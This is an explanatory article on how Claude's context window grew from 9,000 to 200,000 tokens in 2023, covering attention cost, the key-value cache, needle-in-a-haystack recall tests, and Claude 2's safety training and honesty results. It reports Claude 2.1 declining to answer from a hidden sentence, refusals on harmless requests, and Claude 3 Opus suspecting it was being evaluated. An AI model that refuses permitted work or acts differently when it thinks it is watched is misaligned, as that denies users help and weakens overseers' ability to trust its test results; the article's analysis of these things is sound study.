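# Claude 2 and the growth of Claude's context window from 9,000 to 200,000 tokens

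## How a context window works, and how Claude's grew in 2023

The American company Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that read text and write a reply. A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, including both what the user sends and what the model writes back. It is measured in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In May 2023 Anthropic expanded Claude's window from 9,000 tokens, enough for a long magazine article, to 100,000. In July it released Claude 2, a more capable model, together with a public chat website. In November it expanded the window to 200,000 tokens, enough for a book of more than 500 pages.

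### Tokens and the window

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The rules differ from company to company. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the tokenizer for a model family that Meta released in July 2023 and whose design is public. That tokenizer has a list of 32,000 entries, splits every number into single digits, and converts characters missing from the list into raw bytes. The same file can therefore have different lengths for different models, and the rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word is only an average for English.

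The model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each new token it can draw only on what it learned in training and everything in the window so far. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) explains that Claude therefore has no memory of an earlier, separate conversation unless someone pastes it back in. A long chat fills the window just as a long document does, because the window has to hold all the earlier turns. When a document is too long, the user has to split it, summarise it, or search it and send only the passages that seem relevant.

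### Why length is costly

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Its central step is attention, in which the model weighs each token against the earlier ones. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token (call it q) with the key of each earlier token (k), entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

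weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values, using these weights. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the procedure in dozens of layers.

Attention connects a token on page 1 directly to a token on page 300, with no chain of steps between them. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 9,000 tokens has 81 million pairs, one of 100,000 has 10 billion, and one of 200,000 has 40 billion. (A model that connects each token only to earlier ones needs about half as many, but the ratios stay the same.) This hardly mattered in 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* dealt with machine translation, where a sentence usually has fewer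 words than there are numbers in the list representing each word. At such lengths, attention took less computation than the older recurrent designs.

The total computation rises less than 123-fold, though. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) divides the computation in an attention layer into comparing and mixing tokens, which grows with the square of the length, and computing the queries, keys and values, which grows in proportion to the length. Computation in the rest of the model also grows in proportion to the length.

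A rough calculation for Llama 2 70B shows how the computation divides between attention and the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has 70 billion parameters, and each requires about two arithmetic operations per token, or 140 billion in total, whatever the length of the text. buildai's *KV-Cache Sharding & Distributed Inference* lists the model's layout as 80 layers, each with 64 query heads of 128 numbers, so attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. Averaged over a 9,000-token prompt, attention adds 12 billion operations per token, a small increase. Averaged over a 100,000-token prompt, it adds 131 billion, nearly as many as the parameters require. Processing the longer prompt therefore takes about 20 times as much computation for 11 times the text, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens roughly triples it again.

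Even a cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid a running time that grows with the square of the input's length if it has to handle every possible input accurately. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that the running time must grow this way, even for approximate answers, unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is false. They also found an approximation whose running time grows only in proportion to the length, but that time rises steeply as the required precision increases.

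A naive program stores the full grid of scores, so its working memory also grows with the square of the input length. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) showed that a program can avoid this by working through the grid piece by piece. This cut memory overhead 59-fold when running a finished model on 16,384 tokens, but the number of operations still grew with the square of the input length.

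### The key-value cache

One kind of memory does have to grow with the text. Each new token in the reply needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, and since these never change, the computer stores them rather than working them out again. This store is the key-value cache. Its size follows from the design of the model:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

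The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. For Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 327,680 bytes per token, or about a third of a megabyte. The total would be 2.9 gigabytes at 9,000 tokens, 33 at 100,000 and about 65 at 200,000. These lengths are hypothetical because the model's own window was 4,096 tokens.

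*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) uses Llama 3 70B, a later model with the same layout, as its example and assumes that a single AI accelerator chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes, so they need at least two chips. One 200,000-token conversation would take up another 65 gigabytes, or about four fifths of a third chip. A company that serves many customers at once needs that much memory for each conversation of this length it keeps open.

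The cache also slows the reply, since the model must read all of it for every token it writes. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports that in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, attention takes 84.7% of the time between output tokens when the context is 128,000 tokens long, and 97.9% when it is a million.

These figures depend heavily on a model's design. In Llama 2 70B, groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values. Touvron and colleagues used this sharing in their larger models to make them easier to run at scale. Without it, the 70B model's cache at 200,000 tokens would be eight times as large, over 500 gigabytes. Their smallest model, Llama 2 7B, doesn't use sharing, and *PyramidKV* (2024) puts its cache at more than 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. The 70B model, which is ten times its size, needs 33 gigabytes at the same length.

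Nobody outside Anthropic can work out what Claude's long windows cost to run, because the company has not published the number of Claude's parameters, layers or heads. Anthropic also did not explain in its May 2023 announcement how it had lengthened the window, and no later explanation from the company is known.

### May 2023: from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens

Anthropic first extended Claude's context window on 11 May 2023, to 100,000 tokens, and announced the change in *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). The company estimated the new limit at around 75,000 words, which would take an average person more than five hours to read. Businesses that already used Claude got immediate access to the longer window through the API, the interface that lets one company's software send text to another's. Everyone else could request access.

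In a demonstration, Anthropic staff changed one line of *The Great Gatsby*, which is 72,000 tokens long, so that the narrator, Mr. Carraway, became a software engineer working on machine learning tools at Anthropic. They gave Claude Instant the whole novel and asked what was different, and it answered correctly in 22 seconds. Anthropic's *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* describes Claude Instant as the faster and cheaper of its models, so this time does not apply to the main Claude model.

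The demonstration showed that the system could take in a whole novel and answer within half a minute. It is weaker evidence of careful reading, because Anthropic reported only one trial and a software engineer stands out in a novel set in 1922. The question also asked what was different without supplying the original, so the model had to rely on the oddness of the line or on what it had learned in training about a very famous book.

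Anthropic also suggested that for complex questions the long window would probably work much better than vector search, the usual workaround for a short window. In vector search, software splits the documents into passages, represents each passage and the question as lists of numbers, and sends the model only the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Anthropic's claim is plausible when an answer depends on many scattered passages, since a search may miss some of them, but the company gave no measurements to support it.

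### July 2023: Claude 2

Claude 2 followed on 11 July. Businesses could use it through the API for the same price as its predecessor, Claude 1.3, and anyone in the United States or the United Kingdom could try it on a new website, claude.ai, which was still in beta. According to Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), users could enter up to 100,000 tokens in a prompt and get back documents of up to a few thousand tokens.

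Claude 1.3 already had a 100,000-token window before Claude 2 was released, as TheSequence's *Some Key Facts About Anthropic’s Claude 2 Release* pointed out at the time. The change in July was that members of the public could now upload a book without writing any software.

Anthropic trained Claude 2 for a window of 200,000 tokens but supported only 100,000 at launch, according to its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, a technical note that accompanied the November release. The main Claude 2 model card had already mentioned the larger window in July, and TheSequence reported that tests showed the model still benefiting from added text up to 200,000 tokens. The 100,000-token limit was therefore a product decision. Anthropic did not state its reason, but it admitted in the appendix that long contexts had been unreliable in its first implementation, with models sometimes missing information midway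 through a text.

### November 2023: Claude 2.1

Anthropic raised the limit to the full 200,000 tokens on 21 November. *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) says this is roughly 150,000 words, enough to fit whole codebases, the filings companies make before going public, or the *Iliad*. The new version was available through both the API and the website, but only paying Claude Pro subscribers could use the 200,000-token window on the website. Anthropic warned that long tasks might take a few minutes and said it expected the delay to shrink. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo with 128,000 tokens, and Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Claude was now ahead again.

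In the appendix, Anthropic described Claude 2.1 as an update that was "not a new base model". The doubling of the context window in November was therefore a much smaller technical step than the increase from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens in May. Anthropic had already trained Claude 2 to handle the larger window, and it released that capacity in Claude 2.1 with further work on getting the model to use it properly.

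Anthropic's *Model Pricing* (2023), from July, and the version in effect after the release of Claude 2.1 show what a full window cost. Claude 1 and Claude 2 had the same prices on the July list.

| Price list | Model | Window (tokens) | Prompt, per million tokens | Reply, per million tokens | One full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude Instant | 100,000 | $1.63 | $5.51 | $0.16 |
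| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | $11.02 | $32.68 | $1.10 |
| After Claude 2.1 | Claude Instant | 100,000 | $0.80 | $2.40 | $0.08 |
| After Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.0 | 100,000 | $8.00 | $24.00 | $0.80 |
| After Claude 2.1 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | $8.00 | $24.00 | $1.60 |

Anthropic charged a flat rate per token regardless of prompt length, even though standard attention requires more computation per token as the prompt gets longer. The larger expense for customers was sending the same text repeatedly. Asking ten separate questions about a 200,000-token file meant sending the file ten times, for about $16. By 2026, customers could pay a surcharge to have a prompt stored for five minutes or an hour, and each reuse during that time cost a tenth of the normal input price or less.

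### What the better model gained, and what the longer window allowed

At the July launch, Anthropic compared Claude 2 with Claude 1.3 on three tests. On the multiple-choice section of the American bar exam, where candidates apply legal rules to short made-up cases, the score rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. On HumanEval, where the model must write small Python functions that match descriptions and pass automatic checks, it rose from 56.0% to 71.2%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, it rose from 85.2% to 88.0%.

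Programming improved by far the most, whether measured by scores or by errors. The share of failed problems fell by about a third on HumanEval, a fifth on GSM8K and an eighth on the bar exam. Outside coding, the improvement was moderate. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, similarly said in Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic announces the second major release of its Claude large language model* that Claude 2 "feels like a more robust, powerful model".

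These gains show that Anthropic had trained a better model. They can't come from a longer window, because Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 both had windows of 100,000 tokens, and the questions in all three tests fit easily into the 9,000 tokens that Claude had before May.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) offers a more relevant reading test, with multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging some 5,000 tokens. The question writers had read each text in full. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, which showed that skimming was not enough. Human readers with enough time reached 93.5%, while the best models the researchers tried reached 55.4%.

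Anthropic published scores for the Claude 2 models on this test in March 2024, alongside those of their successors. With no worked example in the prompt, Claude 2.0 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly and Claude 2.1 answered 82.8%. With one example, the scores were 84.3% and 85.5%. Both models were far ahead of the 2021 systems but still clearly behind careful human readers. Claude Instant 1.2, the cheap model, scored slightly lower, with 78.7% without an example and 79.3% with one. The comparison doesn't include Claude 1.3, so it doesn't show how much Claude 2 improved on its predecessor at reading.

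The test is also little evidence of how well Claude handles 200,000 tokens. The average text takes up a fortieth of that window and would have fit in the old 9,000-token one. Even the longest texts, at around 10,000 words, fit many times over into Claude 2.0's 100,000 tokens, so the small gain from 2.0 to 2.1 did not come from doubling the window.

The larger window let Claude do jobs in one pass that had previously required splitting up the text. With 9,000 tokens, someone asking about *The Great Gatsby* would have had to give Claude the book in eight or more pieces, and Claude could not have compared the first chapter with the last without a summary of the first. The uses Anthropic listed in May are mostly of this kind: finding the risks in a company's annual reports, comparing lines of argument across legal documents, or loading an entire codebase in order to change it. AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition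 company, had transcribed a 58,000-word podcast and asked Claude questions about all of it. In July, the programming company Sourcegraph said that its coding assistant could now pass far more of a customer's code to the model.

The evidence for these uses at the time came from demonstrations and customers' statements, which show that Claude accepted the texts and gave useful answers but don't include an error rate. In one outside trial, the day after Claude 2's launch, Willison (2023) uploaded a text file to the new website and got back what he called "a workable summary". The file was 34,000 tokens long by the count of an OpenAI tokenizer, nearly four times the size of the old window.

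## Whether Claude 2.1 could find a fact in 200,000 tokens

### What earlier tests had found

To work out an error rate, a tester has to know the right answers in advance and should ideally choose where they appear in the text. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) did both in *Lost in the Middle*, which tested several models, including Claude 1.3, the version before Claude 2.

Their main test used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. With each question the model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search program had picked the others because they resembled the question, so the model could not simply look for the passage on the right topic. The researchers then moved the useful passage up and down the list and counted how often a correct answer turned up in the reply. With 20 passages, Claude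 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as follows:

| Place of the answer among 20 passages | Claude 1.3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 59.9% | 75.8% |
| 5th | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| 10th | 56.8% | 53.8% |
| 15th | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| 20th | 60.1% | 63.2% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth. The paper takes its title from this drop in the middle, which was only about four points for Claude. Irrelevant passages lowered Claude's score more than the answer's position did. Claude scored 76.1% when the prompt held only the right passage, and at most 60.1% when it also held 19 others. The version of Claude 1.3 with the 100,000-token window did no better on these prompts than the version with the shorter window.

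In the other test, the model got a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the code paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect throughout. The accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell as low as 45.6%, though it got every answer right when the researchers put the question both before and after the list. So Claude 1.3 could already pick one exact string out of about 15,000 tokens. The prompts in the Wikipedia test were shorter still, averaging less than 4,500 tokens, so neither test shows much about how Claude would handle a whole book.

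Anthropic tried much longer texts in September 2023. *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) used a government document published after Claude's training data ended, so Claude was unlikely to know its contents. Anthropic staff cut the document into sections, had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each, and discarded the questions that Claude Instant got wrong when given only the relevant section. They then joined random sections into texts of roughly 70,000 and 95,000 tokens, placing the section that held the answer at the start, middle or end.

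Claude 2 answered 93.9% of questions correctly when given just the text and the question. It reached 96.1%, with 36% fewer errors, when the prompt told it to copy out relevant quotes first and showed it examples of correctly answered questions about other parts of the text. Some of the correct answers must have been guesses, since Claude picked the right option 34% of the time when Anthropic gave it a section that did not contain the answer. If the same rate applied here, Claude 2 found about 91% of the facts with the plain prompt and about 94% with the better one. It scored slightly lower on facts in the middle of the longer texts.

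This was the best evidence before the dispute that Claude 2 could use most of its 100,000 tokens. But it came from the company selling the model, and every question was about material that belonged in the text.

### Kamradt's test

Greg Kamradt, an entrepreneur who works with language models, had early access to Claude 2.1 and ran his own test on the day of its release, 21 November 2023. He hid one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asked the model about it, a method now known as the needle-in-a-haystack test. He had tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 8 November, according to the description of his code in Ecosyste.ms' *Needle In A Haystack*.

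The haystack consisted of essays by the startup investor Paul Graham. Kamradt cut them to a set length and inserted the needle, a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. He then asked Claude what the most fun thing to do in the city was, and had GPT-4 grade the reply. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, list 35 lengths from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and 35 needle depths from the top of the text to the bottom, for a total of 1,225 combinations.

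He spaced the depths unevenly, less than half a percentage point apart near the two ends and about seven points apart around the middle, so 20 of the 35 fall within the first or last tenth of the text. The grid is therefore rather coarse in the middle, the region that Liu and colleagues had given people reason to worry about.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that recall was almost perfect at the very first and last positions. Elsewhere, the first losses appeared at about 24,000 tokens. Durner quotes Kamradt as saying that from about 90,000 tokens, recall at the bottom of the document "started to get increasingly worse". The Decoder concluded that anyone who needed reliable answers should still give a model 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time, or use a search database. Kamradt more mildly advised users not to assume that the model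 would find a fact, to word prompts carefully, and to expect better results from shorter inputs.

Kamradt said the Claude run cost about $1,000, which is consistent with the number of tokens he used. The lengths average about 100,000 tokens, so 1,225 prompts come to about 123 million tokens, or $985 at Claude 2.1's price of $8 per million. This suggests that he ran each combination only once, since two runs would have cost nearly $2,000. Each cell on the chart is therefore a single success or failure, and an isolated bad cell could be chance. The overall decline is much harder to dismiss because it is based on 35 trials at every length. But all of those trials used the same needle and question, so the test could not show whether Claude had trouble with long texts in general or with this sentence in particular.

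Anthropic supplied credits to pay for the run. That gave it no obvious influence over the result, which was unwelcome to the company.

GPT-4 Turbo did better on a smaller grid of 15 lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, by 15 depths. Kamradt ran the longer texts twice. Of the 225 cells, 27 show less than full marks, including seven zeros. The weakness appeared at long lengths when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude's tokenizer splits text into more pieces, so the two charts are not quite on the same scale. Durner estimates that GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens correspond to about 151,000 of Claude's. Claude's recall began to fall steadily at 90,000 tokens, which would be about 76,000 on GPT-4 Turbo's scale, well within the range tested on both models.

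### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered in early December with a post that accepted the result but disputed its cause. According to Anthropic, Claude 2.1 had little difficulty finding the sentence but was reluctant to base an answer on it. Claude typically replied that the essay "does not provide a definitive answer" to the question, as flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* reproduces from the post. Anthropic attributed this to training meant to reduce inaccuracies, which included teaching the model not to answer from a document that had too little information to support the answer. Anthropic believed this training had made the model less likely to rely on "an out of place sentence embedded in a broader context", as quoted in AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*.

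The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes Anthropic's own example of this. In the middle of a legal text, staff inserted a line declaring 21 November, the date of Claude 2.1's release, to be "National Needle Hunting Day". Claude would not recognise the holiday when a user asked about it. A careful human reader might well hesitate too, since a line like that in an unrelated legal text looks more like a mistake or a prank than a law.

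Anthropic's remedy was to begin Claude's reply with the sentence "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The natural way to continue from those words is to copy a sentence from the document, and "the essay does not say" no longer fits. Willison (2023) noted in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* that this one change raised the score on Anthropic's evaluation from 27% to 98%.

The 27% figure most likely comes from Anthropic's rerun of the experiment, which AI Sidequest reports, rather than from Kamradt's own run. Kamradt's average was probably higher, because 16 of the 35 lengths he tested were below 90,000 tokens, where Claude still found the needle fairly often.

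### How much the reply explains

Claude 2.1 produced the needle 98% of the time, and a model can't copy the right sentence out of hundreds of pages by luck. Information from almost every position in the text must have been reaching its reply. This is strong evidence from Anthropic that the failures on Kamradt's chart don't mark places in the text that Claude 2.1 couldn't read.

The evidence is weaker on whether Claude had already found the sentence in the runs without priming. The priming sentence removes the option of declining, but it also indicates that the answer should be a single sentence copied from the text, which may make the search itself easier. In Liu and colleagues' test with random codes, a model had no reason to decline, yet repeating the question raised GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% at its worst to a perfect score. A better prompt can evidently improve retrieval as well as willingness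 to answer. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) later extended the test beyond a single needle and concluded that recall depends on the prompt.

Reluctance alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern of Claude's failures in Kamradt's test. Advice about sandwiches is as out of place in 5,000 tokens of Graham's essays as in 150,000, but Claude mostly gave the answer in short texts and mostly failed to in long ones. Claude might become more reluctant as the text gets longer, since one odd line looks weaker against 400 pages than against ten. But Anthropic didn't say this, and a model that gradually loses track of details would produce much the same pattern.

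Anthropic also tested sentences that did belong in their document. AI Sidequest took from the post that Claude did not have the same problem with these. The Decoder reports, however, that the priming sentence improved Claude's answers here too, which suggests that being out of place was not the only cause of the problem.

The blog flyingpenguin objected that the needle was about the "best" thing to do in San Francisco while the question was about the "most fun" thing, so Claude was arguably right to say that the essays gave no definitive answer. The blog also accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts by asking only for the most relevant sentence. A better test would have avoided the mismatch in wording, but the mismatch was the same at every length and for both models, so it can't explain why Claude did worse as the text grew, or why GPT-4 Turbo usually gave the expected answer.

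The priming sentence has a further drawback, because users often don't know whether the answer is in their document. Once its reply begins by introducing the most relevant sentence, Claude will tend to supply one even if the answer isn't there. Anthropic's test documents always contained the answer, so the 98% doesn't measure how often Claude would offer an irrelevant sentence when there was nothing to find. The method is also not much help in piecing together an answer from several parts of a document, which was the main attraction of a long context window.

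### The rerun of March 2024

Anthropic published a better version of the test when it released the Claude 3 models. It used 30 needles rather than one, gave each its own question, and picked a needle at random for every prompt. It also added a second haystack made of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 variations for each combination of length and depth, ten per haystack, where Kamradt had apparently run one. All the prompts ended with a version of the priming sentence, which Anthropic said improved recall "by reducing refusals".

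| Model | Recall at all lengths | Recall at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (smallest) | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (largest) | 99.4% | 98.3% |

These are the most solid figures for Claude 2.1, and they confirm that, with priming, it could usually find a fact anywhere in its window. They are lower than the 98% from December, which suggests that the San Francisco sentence was one of the easier needles once Claude had been told to look for it. Even with a prompt designed to help it, Claude 2.1 missed about one needle in 14 at full length, so a lawyer could not rely on it to find a particular clause in a contract.

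Anthropic gave no breakdown of the remaining misses, so some may still have been refusals. It also published no scores without the priming sentence, so we can't tell from this test how far the reluctance extended beyond the one well-known needle. Genuine lapses would not be surprising, though, since Anthropic had admitted unreliability in its first long-window version. At 200,000 tokens, the newer Haiku and Sonnet did no better than Claude 2.1, and only Opus was clearly ahead.

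In one of the 30 needles used to test Opus, an International Pizza Connoisseurs Association declared figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious combination of pizza toppings. Opus quoted the sentence, as the prompt required, then added that it seemed very out of place among documents about programming languages and startups. It wrote that it suspected someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". VentureBeat reported a post in which Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote that the model seemed to suspect it was being evaluated.

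The remark doesn't require any deep self-awareness, since the sentence was out of place and a test of attention is a sensible guess about why. But it does expose a flaw in the method. A model may pick out a needle that clashes with its surroundings because the needle is odd, without having followed much of the rest. The same oddness had apparently caused refusals in Claude 2.1 and lowered its score, but it may have raised Opus's score by making the needle easier to spot. And if a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is a less certain guide to what it will do with a customer's files.

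Anthropic warned that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improved. Chroma's *Context Rot* suggests that it has, finding that later models scored almost perfectly on the needle test but still became less reliable as their input got longer.

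## Claude 2's safety training, honesty and refusals

Anthropic presented Claude 2 as a safer assistant with a longer context window. In its July 2023 announcement, Anthropic compared the model to a friendly, enthusiastic colleague and said it was harder to prompt into producing offensive or dangerous output. In November, the company claimed that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2. Both improvements depended partly on getting Claude to hold back, which also made it less useful to people with harmless requests.

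### How Anthropic trained Claude to avoid harm

Anthropic first trained Claude 2 to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. A model at that stage will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime, so Anthropic trained Claude 2 further with two methods, which Time magazine described a week after the launch.

One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers for helpfulness and harm. Typically they pick the better of two answers, and a separate program, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

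probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that people should be equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead for A means that they should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Anthropic developed the other method, Constitutional AI, in which the model judges answers by a list of written principles called the constitution. In the first stage, the model answers many questions, criticises each answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Time gives the example of a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. Before this training, the model would explain how. When told to criticise its answer, it would point out that hacking the wifi is illegal and unethical, and it would rewrite the answer to decline the request. Anthropic then trains the model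 on the rewritten answers so that it gives that kind of answer straight away.

In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model much as human choices do, and reinforcement learning follows as before. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile of Claude 2 for business customers, calls this reinforcement from AI feedback and says that Anthropic combined AI judgements with human ones. Time's remark that "the model fine tunes itself" therefore slightly overstates this, since people wrote the principles and supplied some of the feedback.

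Anthropic published the constitution in May 2023. It drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, and included principles meant to capture non-Western perspectives. Many of the principles are worded as a choice between responses, as the second stage requires. For example, one has the model choose the response that is less existentially risky for the human race.

A written list of principles is easier to inspect and change than thousands of individual human judgements. For the Claude 3 models, Anthropic asked the public for input, added a principle about being understanding towards people with disabilities, and reported that this reduced stereotyping. The method's weakness is that it relies on the model's own judgement. If the model misclassifies a harmless question as dangerous, its own criticism will push it towards refusing.

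Anthropic also relied on red teaming, in which people try to make the model produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. Even with these methods, Anthropic still had to decide how cautious the finished model should be, because a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Daniela Amodei told Time that the company made several versions of Claude 2 and picked the one that best met its needs.

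### Whether Claude 2 was twice as harmless

The main safety claim in the July announcement was that Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. That figure came from an internal test on what Anthropic called a large, representative set of harmful prompts. A program scored the answers, and staff regularly checked the results by hand.

Claude 2 could not have given twice as many harmless answers as Claude 1.3 if Claude 1.3 already gave them to more than half of the prompts, as it almost certainly did. The natural reading of the announcement is that harmful answers fell by half, but it gave neither model's rate. A fall from 20% to 10% would matter much more to users than one from 2% to 1%.

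Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 suggests that the rates of harmful answers were low. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version of Its ‘Harmless’ AI*, the company tried 328 harmful prompts, including common tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, and judged four of the answers (1.2%) harmful. With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3%. If the claimed twofold improvement rests on these same prompts, Claude 1.3 would have failed on about eight, and the difference between eight and four could easily be due to chance.

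*HarmBench* (2024), a paper from outside Anthropic, provided better support. It found that Claude 1 complied with 5.6% of harmful requests made directly, and Claude 2 with 1.9%.

The card also reported that people who compared answers from the two models found Claude 2 substantially more helpful and honest than Claude 1.3 but marginally more harmful, according to Credo AI. The announcement left out the finding on harm. Time also described the results on lying and harmful content as mixed.

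The two findings can both be true. The automated test counted how often Claude gave a harmful answer to a prompt designed to get one. A person comparing two answers must choose one even when both are acceptable, and a more helpful answer may look slightly riskier than a curt one. Anthropic reported such comparisons at the time as Elo scores, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. "Marginally" suggests a split much closer to even. So Claude 2 probably failed less often on plainly harmful requests, but it was not twice as safe in every respect.

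Anthropic tested its models for bias with a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Claude 2 gave the fewest stereotyped answers of the Claude models tested. Anthropic had written examples of unbiased answers by hand and trained the model on them, but Time called the improvement slight. Refusals may account for some of the improvement, since a model that doesn't answer can't give a stereotyped answer. According to Gizmodo, the developers acknowledged that Claude 2 refused some of the questions.

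Claude 2 scored 69% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while GPT-4 scored about 60%. Credo AI called this the best result at the time. It also noted that Anthropic had run most of the known evaluations itself and that outsiders often couldn't repeat them. Many of the tests and safety measures were aimed at American English, so the protection was probably weaker in other languages.

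Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* presented the Claude 2 model card as an example of the openness the company wanted from developers. Anthropic was more candid in the card than in the announcement, at least about how Claude 2 compared with Claude 1.3.

### Where Claude 2 stood on catastrophic risk

These tests covered ordinary harms such as abuse, stereotypes and help with crime. In September 2023 Anthropic published a separate framework for catastrophic harms, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and strengthening its safeguards as those abilities grew. The policy sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic placed the Claude models of the time at level 2, which was for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little practical help beyond what a search engine would.

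Claude 2 had been public for two months by then, so the policy did not affect the decision to release it. Claude 2.1 came out after the policy but used the same base model. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first new generation after the policy, and its model card included the catastrophic risk assessments promised in the policy.

The levels have mattered more for later models. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with level 3 protections. It treats the model as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

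### How Claude 2.1 made fewer false statements

Anthropic divided honesty into three parts when it released Claude 2.1. The model should not describe things that aren't there, such as a document nobody has supplied. It should also get facts right from memory and stay faithful to documents it is given.

The claim that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 concerns facts recalled from memory. Anthropic tested the models on what its announcement called "a large set" of complex questions. In its technical appendix, it put the number at 150 and said that many were so hard or specific that it did not expect a language model to answer them correctly. The scoring therefore separated wrong answers from admitted uncertainty. If Claude named Montero as the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, that counted as a false statement, but a reply that it wasn't sure which city was fifth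 did not. Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to say it was unsure.

A model can improve on such a test without learning anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all:

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Declines the 40 answers it is least sure of | 30 | 30 | 40 |
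| Declines 50 at random | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Both kinds of caution halve the number of false statements without adding to the model's knowledge. In the middle row, the model can partly distinguish shaky answers from sound ones, so it loses only a quarter of its right answers. In the last row, it can't distinguish them at all and loses half. Telling the two kinds of caution apart therefore requires counting right answers as well as false statements.

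Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 50% for a pub quiz, where k might be 1, and 90% for a legal filing where a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Anthropic was selling Claude 2.1 to businesses with legal and financial documents, so it had good reason to lean towards caution.

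Anthropic reported similar results on documents. Claude gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than before and was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. According to the appendix, these evaluations were still in early development. One published test gave Claude questions with a set of Wikipedia snippets, and Anthropic tried to remove any question that Claude could answer from memory. That is a fair test of reading, but a few snippets are far shorter than 200,000 tokens.

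Caution could also account for part of this improvement. If a model is more likely to respond that a document doesn't support a claim, it will make fewer false claims of support, but it will also miss some real support. Anthropic gave essentially this explanation for Claude 2.1's failure to report the hidden sentence in the needle test.

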